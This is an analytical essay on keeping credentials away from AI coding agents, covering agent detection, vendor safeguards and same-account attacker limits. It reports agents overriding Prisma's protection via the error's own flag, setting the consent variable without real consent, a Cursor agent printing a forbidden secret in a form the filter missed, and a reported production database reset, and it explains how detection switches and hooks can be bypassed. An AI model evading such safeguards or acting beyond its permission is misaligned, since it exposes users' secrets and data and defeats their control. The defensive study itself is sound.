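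The kernel keeps the process numbers and the links between parent and child processes, so an ordinary program cannot forge them. Program names are much easier to change, because anyone can copy a program under another name. NoxKey concedes this but argues that users don't rename their agents and that vendors want their products to be recognised, since a recognised agent still gets the secret by a safer route. This is a fair argument about companies with a reputation to lose, but it doesn't apply to an agent that is following someone else's instructions after a prompt injection.

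### Hard cases

A tool gives a false positive when it reports an agent but the caller is a person, and a false negative when it misses an agent that is behind the call. Four ordinary situations cause one error or the other, depending on which signal the tool checks.

| Situation | Marker variable | Missing terminal | Ancestor names |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person types in an editor's or online workspace's own terminal | Often a false positive | Correct | False positive if the editor's name is on the list |
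| A new agent is on no list | False negative, unless it sets `AGENT` or `AI_AGENT` | Usually correct | False negative |
| A script that an agent started outlives it | Correct, as long as the script keeps the variable | Usually correct | False negative |
| A person sends output to a file | Correct | False positive | Correct |

The online workspace Replit sets the variable `REPL_ID` for everyone, even when its agent is not in use. Sentry's developers first counted the variable as a sign of an agent but removed it before release. *is-ai-agent* and Aspire still count it, so they classify a person typing commands in Replit as an agent. forjd's *agenthint* (2026), a detection library that reports a confidence between 0 and 1, also accepts `REPL_ID` but gives it a low score.

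Variables specific to one agent can mislead in the same way. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's editor extensions also set `CLAUDECODE` in the editor's own terminal, where a person may be typing. Anthropic therefore offers a second variable, `CLAUDE_CODE_CHILD_SESSION`, which only Claude Code itself sets. Checking for that variable instead would avoid these false positives, but the lists in Sentry's tool, Aspire and *is-ai-agent* don't include it.

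The process check has a similar problem. When a person opens a terminal inside the editor Cursor, the editor is an ancestor of the shell, and its name contains "cursor". Under NoxKey's rule, everything the person types there counts as coming from an agent. In older versions of Cursor, it was hard to tell an agent from a person even by checking environment variables. In *Add AGENT=1 Environment Variable for Composer Runs*, a request on Cursor's forum for a proper marker, one user reported accidentally finding that the agent's shell had an odd value for `PAGER`, the variable that names the program for viewing long text. *is-ai-agent* still uses that value to detect the agent in older versions.

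Detectors depend on someone keeping a list of agents up to date, so they can miss new ones. In February 2026, the command-line tool for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, recognised five AI tools. Copilot (2026) proposed adding 13 more, including Codex and Goose, in *Add comprehensive LLM tool detection support (18 tools)*. Until a change like that reaches users, the command-line tool treats the missing agents as people.

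The model-sharing site Hugging Face avoids part of the delay by downloading its list. Hugging Face's *Designing the hf CLI as an agent-optimized way to work* (2026) explains that the site's command-line tool, `hf`, reads the variables that agents set and adds the agent's name to each request it sends. Installed copies refresh the list once a day. However, the detection code that Hugging Face (2026) publishes has no built-in list, so if it can't download one and has no saved copy, it reports no agent whatever the variables contain.

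The same system gives a rough idea of how often lists fall behind. According to Hugging Face, 37.7% of the requests it attributed to agents in June 2026 came from "unknown" agents, which had set a common variable to a value the software couldn't match to a listed name. Some of these may be well-known agents. Under the published code and list, Copilot in VS Code would count as unknown unless one of three other Copilot variables was also present, because its `AI_AGENT` value differs from its listed name. Between April and May, the unknown share rose from 4.5% to 59.8% while Claude Code's fell from 67.8% to 6.4%, which looks more like a labelling problem than a sudden change in which agents people used. Hugging Face advises against comparisons with April, when it was still introducing the system.

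An "unknown" result is still a successful detection for a tool that only needs to know whether an agent is present, which is a good argument for a common variable. The percentages exclude agents with no recognised variable, so they don't measure how many agents the system misses completely.

A script can also outlive the agent that started it. For example, an agent might start a long upload in the background before the user closes the harness. When a process ends, the operating system gives its children a new parent, usually process 1. If the shell and the harness have both ended, searching up through the script's parent processes leads straight to process 1 and finds no agent. The script still has its copy of `CLAUDECODE`, so checking the variable correctly shows that an agent started it. But if an agent starts a terminal session that stays open, the variable may still be set when a person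 later types in it, and the check would then wrongly detect an agent.

The last case, output sent to a file, matters more for commands that handle credentials than for most others, because people often send a secret straight to the clipboard or another program to keep it off the screen. A tool that refuses whenever there is no terminal blocks this precaution but still prints the secret for an agent that has a terminal.

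### What each error costs

If a tool only adapts its output, neither kind of detection error is serious. A false positive gives a person plain text instead of a coloured table, and a false negative may leave an agent stuck at a question it can't answer. If a tool guards a credential, a false positive keeps people from their own secret, and a false negative lets the secret into the agent's context window. A leak does more harm than a refusal, so such a tool should accept some false positives to avoid false negatives.

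People will look for a way to switch off a check that wrongly refuses them every day, and many detectors provide one. In gechr's *agent* (2026), a Go library, setting `AGENT` to `0`, `false`, `no` or `off` produces a negative result even when a marker such as `CLAUDECODE` is present. *agenthint* checks for a variable named `AGENTHINT_DISABLE` before any other signal, and then for one that forces a positive result.

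These switches make sense for people who want their usual output back, but they are risky in a tool that guards secrets. If a user puts `AGENTHINT_DISABLE` in a shell start-up file to stop false positives, every agent later started from that shell inherits it, and a guard built on *agenthint* stops detecting any of them, even though no one has attacked it. An agent can also set the variable itself when it runs the command.

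### Built for formatting and counting

What developers wanted from detection helps explain the off switches. ianlet's proposal was about error messages, the amount of detail in output, and questions that an agent can't answer. `hf` shows people a table cut to fit the screen and gives agents the full records as plain text. It asks a person to confirm before deleting a repository, but when an agent tries to delete one, the command fails so that the agent doesn't wait at a prompt, and the error message names the option that skips the confirmation.

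The other main use of detection is to measure how much agents use a product. Hugging Face began tracking agents in April 2026 and soon reported about 39,500 users and 48.6 million requests for Claude Code, with Codex close behind. Sentry, Aspire and GitHub's command-line tool record the agent in their usage data, and Prolific's *agentenv* (2026) exists only to add the agent's name to requests to the company's servers. Vercel also suggests using its library to turn on experimental features for agents. A detector that is usually right is good enough for most of these purposes, and its developers have no reason to make it hard to fool.

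Several of them warn against using detection for anything stricter. *agenthint* tells developers to "treat detection as a hint, never as a security boundary", and rules out using it to decide who may do what. A developer of Shopify's command-line tool, zzooeeyy (2026), in *[Prototype] ZL*, drafted a change that would keep a separate login session for each detected agent. The draft notes that agents can fake any of the variables, so no security decision should depend on the result.

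### What a result justifies believing

A specific marker, such as `CODEX_THREAD_ID` or an ancestor process named `claude`, is fairly good evidence that an agent started the program or that a person is working inside an agent's product. People seldom have a reason to imitate an agent if the only effect is that a tool refuses them things, so most false positives will be accidents like those Replit produces. A missing terminal alone is much weaker evidence, because ordinary scripts and careful people run programs without one every day.

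A negative result means only that the detector found none of the signals it looks for. The caller may be a person, a scheduled job, an unlisted agent, or an agent whose marker some process removed before the call reached the tool. No signal in use here positively identifies a person, so a longer list makes negative results more reliable but never conclusive. `deploy token` can reasonably refuse to print the token after a positive result, but a negative result provides little more information about the caller than not checking at all.

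## Restricting commands that reveal credentials

Whether or not a tool tries to detect agents, its developers have to decide which commands to restrict. An agent couldn't do its work if the tool refused every command, so most tools are designed to let the agent use a credential without revealing it. For example, `deploy publish` and `deploy token` both read the token in `~/.deploy/token`. Only `deploy token` is credential-revealing, because it prints the token, while `deploy publish` sends the token to the hosting company and prints the address of the new site.

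Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) explain in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* that if a secret never enters the context window, most of the copies that could leak later never exist. They add that an agent can still use a key it has never seen to delete data, if the key permits it, so something else has to limit what the agent does with its access. They work for Corvic AI, which sells a credential vault.

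It isn't clear how often ordinary programs print credentials. Chen and colleagues found about a thousand cases in their sample of agent skills. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, examined all 48,682 skills in another marketplace and confirmed only 22 leaks. They counted a case only if a real secret reached the output, which ruled out about 95% of the cases their software flagged, including some that printed only a variable's name or a masked preview. The studies used different marketplaces and methods, so neither figure establishes how common such leaks are in general. Commands that exist to show a credential are a clearer target for restrictions, since they reveal it every time.

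### Hard cases

Some commands reveal credentials that nobody asked for. Until May 2026, `sf org display`, a command from the business-software company Salesforce, listed an access token alongside an account's web address, username and version number. An agent that wanted only the address also got the token, so the command was credential-revealing regardless of why the agent ran it.

A command that writes a credential to a file is harder to classify. Amazon Web Services gives agents an example command that fetches a password and saves it in a configuration file, of the kind many programs need. The command prints nothing, so by the definition above it only uses the password, but it leaves the password in plain text in a file the agent can open.

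An agent doesn't initially see the value of a credential stored in an environment variable. If its later commands run in the same shell, though, it will see the value if it lists the variables while looking for a missing setting.

These two commands help prevent accidental exposure, because the credential stays out of the context window unless the agent takes another step. They are little better than printing the credential if an attacker is using the same account, because the attacker would take that step deliberately.

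A tool can also reveal part of a credential. NoxKey shows agents the first eight characters of a value without asking for the user's fingerprint, and calls this safe. This is true for a live Stripe key, whose first eight characters are always `sk_live_`, but the preview would reveal an entire eight-character password unless NoxKey treats short values differently.

### Refusing when an agent is detected

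When NoxKey finds a known agent among a caller's ancestor processes, it does not let the caller print a secret's raw value, copy it to the clipboard or export secrets in bulk. It returns the message "This operation is not available to AI agents," so the agent can explain to the user why it stopped.

NoxKey still lets the agent use individual secrets, through what it calls an encrypted handoff:

1. The agent, or a script it started, requests a secret such as `STRIPE_KEY`, and the user approves with a fingerprint.
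2. NoxKey writes a short script to a private temporary folder, in a file that only the user's account can read. One line of the script sets `STRIPE_KEY` in the shell, and the next deletes the script.
3. NoxKey returns a command that runs the script, such as `source '/tmp/noxkey-mcp-xyz/secrets.sh'`. This path is all that enters the context window.
4. The shell runs the script and now holds the variable. Programs started from that shell, such as a deployment tool, inherit it.
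5. If nothing runs the script, NoxKey removes it after a short time.

In the version that *The Encrypted Handoff* describes, NoxKey kept the secret out of the agent's context window by giving the agent a file path instead of the value. This would have worked without encryption, which added little. NoxKey sent the one-time key and the encrypted secret over the same local channel, so a program able to read that channel would have received both. The temporary script then held the secret in plain text.

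NoxKey's developers acknowledge the other limits. The agent can still print the variable after the handoff. Every program the agent starts inherits the variable, including any malicious package in the project. An agent missing from NoxKey's list gets the plain value, just as a person would. The developers say their goal is to make accidental exposure impossible, and they accept that deliberate access remains possible. But an agent can still expose the secret by accident if it prints all its variables while debugging. NoxKey tries to catch this with a second check on the output, which is a form of redaction.

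### Consent that the agent passes on

Prisma makes widely used tools for managing databases. Its command `prisma migrate reset` deletes a development database and rebuilds its structure without the data. The command doesn't reveal a credential, but it uses the one in the project's settings to delete data permanently. A tool could put the same kind of check in front of a command that prints a token.

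Prisma (2025) added the check in version 6.15, released on August 27, 2025. The tool looks for signs of six agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI. If one of them tries to reset a database with the option that skips the usual confirmation, the command fails with an error message containing instructions for the agent to explain what it was about to do, warn that the data will be lost, find out whether the database is for development or production, and ask the user for consent.

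According to Prisma's documentation, after the user consents, "the AI sets" a variable named `PRISMA_USER_CONSENT_FOR_DANGEROUS_AI_ACTION` to report that consent and runs the command again. Prisma's tool can check that the variable is set, but not whether anybody agreed. If the user types "just fix it" and the agent takes this as permission to erase everything, the reset goes ahead.

The check may still prevent a lot of accidents. The model gets the warning just as it is about to act, whereas it may have read an instruction file many steps earlier. Yang and colleagues found that agents on benign tasks kept to clearly stated limits, and Prisma's message is very clear. Prisma gives no figures for how often agents ask before they set the variable.

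Prisma also recommends a written rule. *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md* (Sundarani, 2026) offers one that requires an agent to show Prisma's warning to the user and never approve the action itself. It describes Prisma's built-in check as a backstop for such instructions. But the check works only if the agent obeys the instructions in the error message, and an agent that ignores the written rule is likely to ignore those too. The check also covers only Prisma's own destructive commands, so an agent can delete the same data through any other database program.

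The credential-replacement tool described in rotate-cli's *Agent mode* relies even more on the caller. Its stricter rules include requiring a reason for every change and capping the number of credentials replaced in one run. They apply only if the caller sets a variable that turns on agent mode, so an agent that doesn't set it gets the looser rules meant for people. A person who starts an unattended agent can set the variable beforehand, but if they forget, the agent may run under the looser rules.

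By July 2026, Prisma had decided that warnings were not enough. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, writes that agents often bypass a warning if that looks like the way to finish the task. Older versions of Prisma made this easy because the error message included the option that overrode the protection, and an agent trying to make the command succeed used it.

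Prisma 8 therefore has no reset command. For everyday changes, it instead has `db update`, which stops when a change would destroy data and lists each operation responsible. Approval covers only the operations on that list. A saved change to the database's structure runs only if the database is at the exact version the change was written for, which should catch many cases of an agent connected to the wrong database. These protections apply whether or not the caller is an agent, so errors in detecting agents don't affect them.

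Madden describes an incident that shows how little a check on one command may cover. In late July, ten minutes into a session with an agent, a developer found every table in a production database empty. Madden attributes such losses to the "shadow database", a scratch database that older versions of Prisma erase without asking at the start of each run. A wrong setting can make Prisma use a real database as the shadow database. The AI Incident Database lists what may be the same event, in which Claude Opus 5 reportedly reset a live database during work with Prisma. If the shadow database was the cause, a consent check on `reset` would not have prevented the loss.

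Madden concedes that even with the dangerous commands gone, no "tool can physically stop a process that holds those keys" from connecting to the database directly.

### A separate command for revealing

Salesforce changed its command-line tool for everyone, without trying to detect agents. A security review had found that ordinary commands were exposing credentials, and Salesforce was concerned that coding agents often store their logs in plain text. From May 27, 2026, it removed access tokens, passwords and login addresses that contain credentials from the output of 11 commands. `sf org display` still shows an account's details, but it replaces the token with a note naming the command that reveals it.

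Three new commands exist only to show these credentials. For example, `sf org auth show-access-token` prints a warning, asks for confirmation and then displays the token. Salesforce recommends that developers forbid agents to run any of the three. In Claude Code, the single deny rule `Bash(sf org auth show-*)` would cover them.

Before the change, a developer could keep the token out of the context window only by blocking `sf org display` completely, which also kept the agent from checking which account it was connected to. Yan, who counted how many written security rules Claude Code could enforce, would not have accepted that block as a matching control because it stops too many safe actions. Salesforce made the restriction easy to write in any harness by moving the token to its own command.

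The confirmation prompt is a much weaker protection than the deny rule. According to Salesforce's *View Org Authentication Secrets*, the prompt doesn't appear when the caller requests output in JSON, a format that programs can read easily, because automated jobs have nobody to answer it. Agents often request JSON, and Sundarani's recommended rules direct them to use it wherever a tool offers it. An agent could therefore skip the prompt unintentionally, so a developer who wants the protection needs the deny rule.

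To avoid breaking existing scripts, Salesforce also provided a temporary environment variable, `SF_TEMP_SHOW_SECRETS`, that put the credentials back in the old output. It planned to remove the variable in summer 2026. On versions that still accept it, every agent started from a shell where the user has set the variable inherits it, and `sf org display` reveals the token again.

NoxKey could use the same approach. Its handoff doesn't depend on knowing who called, so NoxKey could use it to deliver secrets to every caller and print a raw value only through a separate command. People would have to type a little more to see their own secrets, but an agent missing from the list would no longer receive plain text by default.

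### Intercepting the request

The AWS Secrets Manager command `get-secret-value` is designed to print a secret. AWS kept this command but tries to stop agents from calling it. On June 17, AWS (2026) announced an add-on for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor that contains written guidance and a hook. The guidance forbids the agent from retrieving secrets and teaches it another way to use them. According to AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents*, the hook blocks the retrieval command, equivalent calls in scripts or other tools, and direct requests to a local service that caches secrets.

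When the hook blocks a call, the agent gets a message explaining what to do instead. It should write a reference to the secret and run the command through a small program named `asm-exec`. If the deploy token were in Secrets Manager, and `deploy` accepted a token as an argument, the agent could propose:

```
asm-exec -- deploy publish --token {{resolve:secretsmanager:site/deploy-token}}
```

The hook allows this command because it isn't a request to display the secret. `asm-exec` finds the reference, fetches the token from the local service or Amazon's servers, and replaces the reference with it. It then starts `deploy` as a child process with the real token. `deploy` prints the new site's address, and the harness adds that to the context window. The context window contains the secret's name but not its value.

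The June announcement said that the guidance and a separate process that fills in secrets together "ensure plaintext secrets never appear in model context". The documentation instead calls the add-on "a best-effort defense, not a security boundary" and says that it stops the most common leak but can be bypassed. The documentation is right, because secrets can still leak by accident. AWS describes no filter on what the child process prints, so if `deploy` includes its arguments in an error message, the token reaches the context window.

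Other programs on the same account can usually also see a running program's arguments. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a key that entered an agent's transcript when a debugging command listed the running programs, one of which had been started with the key in its command line. NoxKey's handoff avoids this leak when a program reads the secret from its environment, but the agent's shell then keeps the value.

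A harder problem is that `asm-exec` needs permission to fetch the secret. In the set-up AWS documents, it can use the Amazon credentials on the user's machine, which also permit direct retrieval. Removing that permission would break the references, so the server can't block commands that reveal the secret while allowing those that only use it. The hook has to distinguish them by the form of the request. AWS advises developers to limit which secrets those credentials can fetch and to monitor access, measures that apply whatever command the agent runs.

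Hooks and deny rules that list forbidden commands often fail to block everything they target. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, tested 1,709 command denylists from GitHub and found that 69.0 to 98.6% did not fully block the intended operations. They tested operations on files, so these figures don't measure how often AWS's hook or a deny rule on Salesforce's new commands would fail. Blocking is easier in those two cases because each covers a small set of commands with a single purpose, but the hook and the rule have the same weakness, since they recognise only particular forms of a request.

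### Redacting the output

Redaction lets the command run, then removes secrets from its output before the harness adds it to the context window. It can catch accidents that the other designs miss, such as `deploy` printing its own arguments. 1Password's `op run` command gives secrets to a program through environment variables and conceals any that the program accidentally prints. NoxKey's second check uses a hook to scan each tool's output for the first eight characters of stored secrets, and replaces any output that contains them with a warning. This could cause false alarms. Every live Stripe key starts with the same eight characters, so if one is stored, a made-up key in a manual could trigger the warning.

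The simplest method is to compare the output with a list of known secrets and replace exact matches. This is quick and rarely removes anything else, but it works only if the secret is on the list and appears in the output in the same form. Programs routinely reformat text, for example to fit it into a web address or split it across lines. GitHub's *Secrets* warns that redaction in the logs of its automated jobs "is not guaranteed" because there are many ways to transform a value.

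GitHub's redaction can miss a secret even when its form doesn't change. The software can redact only secrets used in the current job. GitHub's documentation for its code scanner explains that the software also doesn't redact values derived from another secret. For example, if a developer stores a username and password together as one secret and a job extracts the password, the software doesn't redact the password when it appears alone.

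Cursor's hosted agents had the same weakness. In *Agent was able to print Runtime secret*, a user reports asking an agent to print a test secret. The filter hid the value at first, but the agent then produced it in a form the filter didn't recognise. Cursor's staff confirmed that the filter detected only exact matches and called this a known limitation, with no date for a fix. No attacker was involved, and the agent revealed the secret to complete the user's request even though its built-in instructions forbade it.

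A filter can instead look for text in the typical format of a credential, which lets it catch secrets that aren't on any list. It will miss a password that looks like an ordinary word, and it may hide a harmless string that looks like a key.

Xia and Park tested such a filter, which replaced recognised secrets with labels, on 200 artificial agent sessions containing 852 planted credentials. It leaked 23.5% of them, mainly because some credentials were split up or embedded in other text. That is 200 credentials, and at least one leaked in every session, so each session leaked exactly one. The rate therefore probably reflects how the researchers planted the difficult cases and is weak evidence about ordinary use. Their own system, SlotGuard, links different appearances of the same secret across a session and leaked none, but Xia and Park don't claim that it finds every secret outside their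 test.

Redaction can also make the agent worse at its task, because a model that receives a label instead of a key may respond as if the key is missing. SlotGuard replaces each secret with a fake value in the same format and restores the real one when a local tool needs it. Four models completed 89.5% to 100% of 200 test tasks with SlotGuard, compared with 2.5% when a filter replaced sensitive values with generic labels. The filters in this test also hid file paths, which agents need constantly, so hiding only credentials would reduce success far less.

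### Which of these are enforced

The table applies the three tests for an enforced restriction to each design.

| Design | Who decides | Can the agent change the decision or its inputs? | Does another route lead to the same result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoxKey's refusals and handoff | NoxKey, in a separate process | Partly, because detection relies on program names | Yes, the variable in the shell after a handoff |
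| Prisma's consent check | Prisma's tool | Yes, the agent sets the consent variable | Yes, another database program |
| Salesforce's reveal commands, with a deny rule | The harness | Sometimes, through the settings files | Yes, the token that `sf` keeps for its own use |
| AWS's hook and references | The hook | Partly, because the agent writes the request that the hook examines | Yes, the user's own permission to fetch the secret |
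| Output redaction | A filter in the harness or the tool | Partly, because the agent influences the form of the output | Yes, a command can send the secret elsewhere without printing it |

All five restrictions are advisory against an attacker using the same account, because that attacker can still reach the credential or the permission to fetch it. They differ more in how they handle accidents. Salesforce's change is the most dependable, since any agent, known or unknown, that runs `sf org display` for some other reason gets no token. Prisma's check relies most on the agent behaving well, and the company seems to have reached a similar view, since it decided to remove the reset command.

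Developers could combine the designs in a tool that leaves credentials out of ordinary output, provides one reveal command that a harness can deny, and redacts any credentials that still appear. This would prevent more accidents than any single measure, but an attacker could still obtain credentials through any route that all three leave open.

### Whether refusals drive people back to plaintext files

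NoxKey's developers considered refusing to give agents any credentials but decided against it. They argue that a developer whose agent can't get a Stripe key will paste the key into a plaintext `.env` file. NoxKey sells an alternative to such files and gives no evidence of how many developers would do this. The argument is still plausible, because creating the file takes seconds and the developer has work to finish.

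Salesforce's change produced a small example of this behavior. In *INVALID_SESSION_ID* (2026), a discussion about an editor add-on for Salesforce programmers, a user describes losing the connection after tokens disappeared from the output. The user chose the quickest fix, setting `SF_TEMP_SHOW_SECRETS`, and "everything started working again". This also made the tokens visible again to any agent that inherited the variable. A reply on May 29, two days after the change took effect, pointed out that the add-on had already been updated to work with the new commands, which was a safer fix.

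This supports giving agents a working way to use a credential, but not letting them read it. NoxKey itself refuses to print raw values for agents. Credentials that the agent's task never requires are a separate case. A developer has no reason to put an administrator's password in `.env` for an agent that only edits web pages, so a tool can refuse a request for that password outright with little downside.

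The handoff is better than a `.env` file when the agent requests one secret for one task, because the value stays in one shell instead of remaining on the disk for months. But NoxKey also lets an agent request every secret in a project at once, and a single fingerprint can cover further requests for up to several hours. All of the project's secrets are then in the shell's environment, where one command can print them, which brings back much of the risk of using a `.env` file.

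## An attacker who shares the user's account

Every restriction described so far leaves a same-account attacker some way to get or use the credential. Better programming would close only some of these gaps. The following argument shows why a refusal built into a local tool can't stop this attacker and what a defender would have to change.

### Who the attacker is

A same-account attacker, such as malware from a software package or an agent following a prompt injection, can do what the operating system lets the user's programs do. It can read files, start other programs, change settings and wait for the user to log in somewhere. Without administrator rights, it can't open another account's private files or alter the operating system, and it can't supply the user's fingerprint.

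A careless agent has the same permissions as this attacker but isn't trying to get the credential, so a refusal is often enough to stop it. A remote attacker has no code on the machine but can use a prompt injection to make the agent act for them, within the limits the harness enforces. An administrator can open every account's files and replace the software that applies the rules.

An attacker who shares the user's account but starts without administrator rights may gain them later. On many personal computers the user is also an administrator, who only has to confirm a prompt or type a password to use those rights. *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* lists the Windows prompt, User Account Control, among the features for which Microsoft doesn't normally issue a security update when someone finds a way to bypass them.

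### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent's processes run under the user's account.
2. The operating system decides what a process may do mainly by its account.
3. The credential, or a program that will hand it over or use it on request, is reachable from that account.
4. No step requires something that only the person can supply, such as a fingerprint.

If all four are true, a same-account attacker can obtain or use the credential, whatever a cooperating tool refuses to do.

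For example, an agent runs under the developer's account, which owns the deploy token file, `~/.deploy/token`. The operating system lets the account's programs open the file without anyone touching a fingerprint reader, so the agent can read the token even if the `deploy token` command refuses all agents.

text/plain's *(The Futility of) Keeping Secrets from Yourself* (2023) puts the general rule bluntly: a design is doomed if it relies on a program to keep a secret from an attacker on the same machine. Whatever the program does to hide the secret, the attacker can undo. The rule covers saved passwords and API keys, and also the keys that film companies use to prevent copying.

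The phrase "obtain or use" in the conclusion covers two cases that do different amounts of harm. An attacker with a copy of a token can use it from anywhere until it expires or someone revokes it. An attacker who can only use the token through the user's machine loses access when the user removes the malware or stops the agent. Several of the stronger protections below prevent copying but not use.

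The first premise is true of any agent that a user starts normally. It is false of an agent on a provider's servers, and only partly true of a sandboxed agent, which may run under the user's account but with fewer rights. The other three premises need more examination, particularly the second, because operating systems sometimes distinguish between programs that belong to the same user.

### The Mac keychain

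macOS probably goes furthest in separating one user's programs. Its traditional keychain attaches an access control list to each item. According to Apple's *Access Control Lists*, each entry in the list names certain operations, such as signing with a private key, and the programs trusted to perform them. When a program requests an item, macOS checks the list:

1. If no entry covers the operation, macOS refuses.
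2. If an entry covers it and names the program as trusted, macOS grants access without asking the user.
3. If an entry covers it but doesn't name the program, macOS asks the user, who can choose Deny, Allow or Always Allow. The last choice adds the program to the list.

Access here doesn't depend on the account alone, so a well-chosen list of trusted programs makes the second premise false for that item, but a badly chosen list makes no difference. Silverfort's *Skipping the lock* describes how Claude Code saved its own login on a Mac. It used a general-purpose Apple tool to create the keychain item. By default, macOS trusts whichever program creates an item, so it trusted that tool. Any program under the account can run the tool, and so could get the login without a prompt, along with the tokens for other services that the user had connected to Claude Code.

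Anthropic's desktop app, Claude Desktop, protects the same kind of login much better. It keeps its tokens encrypted in a file and stores only the encryption key in the keychain. The key's list of trusted apps contains only Claude Desktop. When Silverfort tried to read the key with the same Apple tool, macOS asked for the user's password.

Silverfort reported the difference to Anthropic in June 2026. Anthropic closed the report 19 minutes later as out of scope. It said it fully trusts processes run by the same user, so a separate list for each program would add no meaningful boundary. A month later it hadn't changed that classification, but it was tracking a stricter list as an extra layer of defence.

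Anthropic's position is reasonable when an attacker only uses the login, because malware could start Claude Code and have it act for the user even under a stricter list. The position is weaker for theft, because under Claude Desktop's list, a thief has to get past a password prompt before copying anything. The stolen login includes a long-lived refresh token. Silverfort, which sells identity security, repeated the theft with Claude Code connected through a company gateway that limits sessions to about an hour. A thief who could reach the company's private network could still use the stolen login to start new sessions for as long as the company left the user's account enabled.

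Apple also has a newer keychain that relies on code signing. A code signature identifies a program's developer and shows whether the program has changed since the developer signed it. Apple's *TN3137* explains that macOS uses the signed program to determine which groups of keychain items that program may access. A developer needs this keychain to protect an item with a fingerprint or to keep a key in the Secure Enclave, hardware in the Mac that can use a key without releasing it.

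Command-line tools usually don't get these protections. The newer keychain requires an authorization file stored in an app's folder structure, which command-line tools normally lack. A developer can get around this by wrapping the tool in a dummy app, but many won't. Coding agents and the tools they run are mostly command-line programs.

The older keychain also checks signatures, using partition lists that Apple added long after designing it. In *Login Keychain Access Autmation*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer says that Apple's keychain editor doesn't support these lists and that there is no public API for changing them. With two keychains and two sets of rules, it isn't surprising that a developer would save a login with the default list.

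### Inspecting other processes on Linux

A program has to hold a credential in memory while using it, so an attacker who can read another program's memory doesn't need the credential file. The Linux kernel's *Yama* documentation calls it a "particularly troubling weakness" that a single user can examine the memory of any of their processes. Its example is an attacker who compromises a chat program and then extracts credentials from the user's browser and remote login sessions.

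Yama, an optional part of the kernel, can limit this. In its commonly used restricted mode, a process can normally attach to its own descendants but not to the user's other programs. This helps against malware in an unrelated program, but less against an agent, because the tools that use credentials are usually started by the agent and are therefore its descendants.

Yama's restricted mode also doesn't stop programs from reading another process's environment variables. Linux keeps a record of the variables each process started with, and other programs can read it if they pass a permission check that Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* describes. This check is less strict than the one for attaching to a process, and a program under the same account normally passes. A secret that NoxKey's handoff adds to a running shell therefore doesn't appear in the shell's own record, but it does appear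 in the record of each program the shell starts afterwards.

### Chrome's encrypted cookies

When someone logs in to a website, the browser stores a cookie that keeps them logged in. Anyone who copies the cookie can often use the account without the password. Google's attempts to protect these cookies are a good test of the second premise, because Google controls the browser and has worked on the problem for years.

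On Windows, Chrome used to encrypt cookies with a system service called the Data Protection API. This service protects the data from other users of the computer but, as Google (2024) explained, not from a malicious program running as the logged-in user. In July 2024, Google therefore introduced app-bound encryption, in which a separate service with system privileges records Chrome's identity in the encrypted data and decrypts it only for Chrome.

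Google said malware could get around the new protection by gaining system privileges or by inserting code into Chrome, which the service would then treat as Chrome itself. The second method doesn't necessarily require administrator rights. The Microsoft Edge team's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* explains that an ordinary Windows program can run code inside another program at the same permission level. Google hoped antivirus software would detect such behaviour more easily than it could detect a program reading a file.

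Novick (2025) reports in *C4 Bomb* that app-bound encryption temporarily disrupted cookie-stealing malware and forced the malware's developers to adapt quickly. But Novick's team at the security company CyberArk found a way to decrypt the cookies using an account with few privileges.

By April 2026, Google had concluded that there is no reliable way to prevent cookie theft "using software alone on any operating system" (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026, *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*). With Device Bound Session Credentials, Chrome creates a private key in the computer's security hardware, which never releases it. The website issues only short-lived cookies, and Chrome has to prove that it has the key before the website issues another. A thief who copies a cookie to another machine can't renew it, so the cookie soon becomes useless.

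Google has seen a significant reduction in session theft where it uses Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), though it gives no figure. In May, the company turned DBSC on by default in Chrome on Windows for customers of its Workspace office software, according to *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Each website has to add support for it. DBSC mainly prevents attackers from copying a session to another machine, so malware that stays on the user's machine may be able to use the session there while Chrome keeps renewing it.

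The second premise therefore has exceptions, but most are partial. A defender who relies on an exception has to know which program the system trusts and whether another program can get the trusted program to act for it.

### What the account can reach

Whether the third premise holds depends on where the user keeps each credential. *Securing API Keys on Your Workstation* compares the common storage options by whether malware running as the user could read a secret without approval, and how much else it would get.

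| Store | Can malware running as the user read it without approval? | What one compromise exposes |
|---|---|---|
| A plaintext file such as `.env` | Yes | The keys in that file |
| The system keychain | Yes, while unlocked, though macOS may ask first | The items in that keychain |
| A password manager that asks for approval | No | Everything in the account, after one approval |
| A password manager limited to one vault | No | That vault |
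| An automated account for a password manager | Its token is stored where programs can use it | The vaults that the token opens |

The last row shows how a credential can remain reachable after someone moves it. A developer might move every key into a password manager, then store a token on the laptop so that scripts can fetch the keys unattended. Anyone who can read that token can retrieve all the keys, even though they are no longer on the disk. AWS's set-up for agents has the same problem, because the user's own Amazon credentials can also be used to retrieve the secrets directly.

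Security hardware offers better protection for keys that only need to sign things. The Mac program Secretive keeps SSH keys, used to log in to other computers, in the Secure Enclave. Software running as the user can't export the keys and has to request each signature, and Secretive can require the user's fingerprint before signing. An attacker can still request a signature, so protection against use of the keys depends on the fourth premise.

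### Whether anything needs the person

The "No" in the table assumes that only the user can give the approval. Infantino, Ali and colleagues tested this assumption for password managers' desktop applications in *Vault Raider*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They tested the macOS, Windows and Linux versions, where available, of 1Password, Keeper, LastPass, KeePassXC and MacPass, all of which can fill in passwords for programs other than browsers.

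Their attacker was a malicious application that the user had installed. It had no administrator rights and exploited no bugs in the operating system. The password manager was running, unlocked and filled with fake credentials. On macOS, the user had also granted the application the Accessibility permission, which lets one program control others. The researchers considered this realistic because about 20 of the 100 most popular free apps in Apple's store request it. An agent that clicks and types on a Mac's screen generally needs this permission too.

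The test application obtained usernames, passwords and one-time login codes from all five managers. It also got payment-card details from 1Password, Keeper and LastPass. Obtaining each username and password took 4 to 17 seconds, depending on the manager. On macOS and Windows the user would have seen little or nothing, while on Linux the password manager's window stayed visible throughout.

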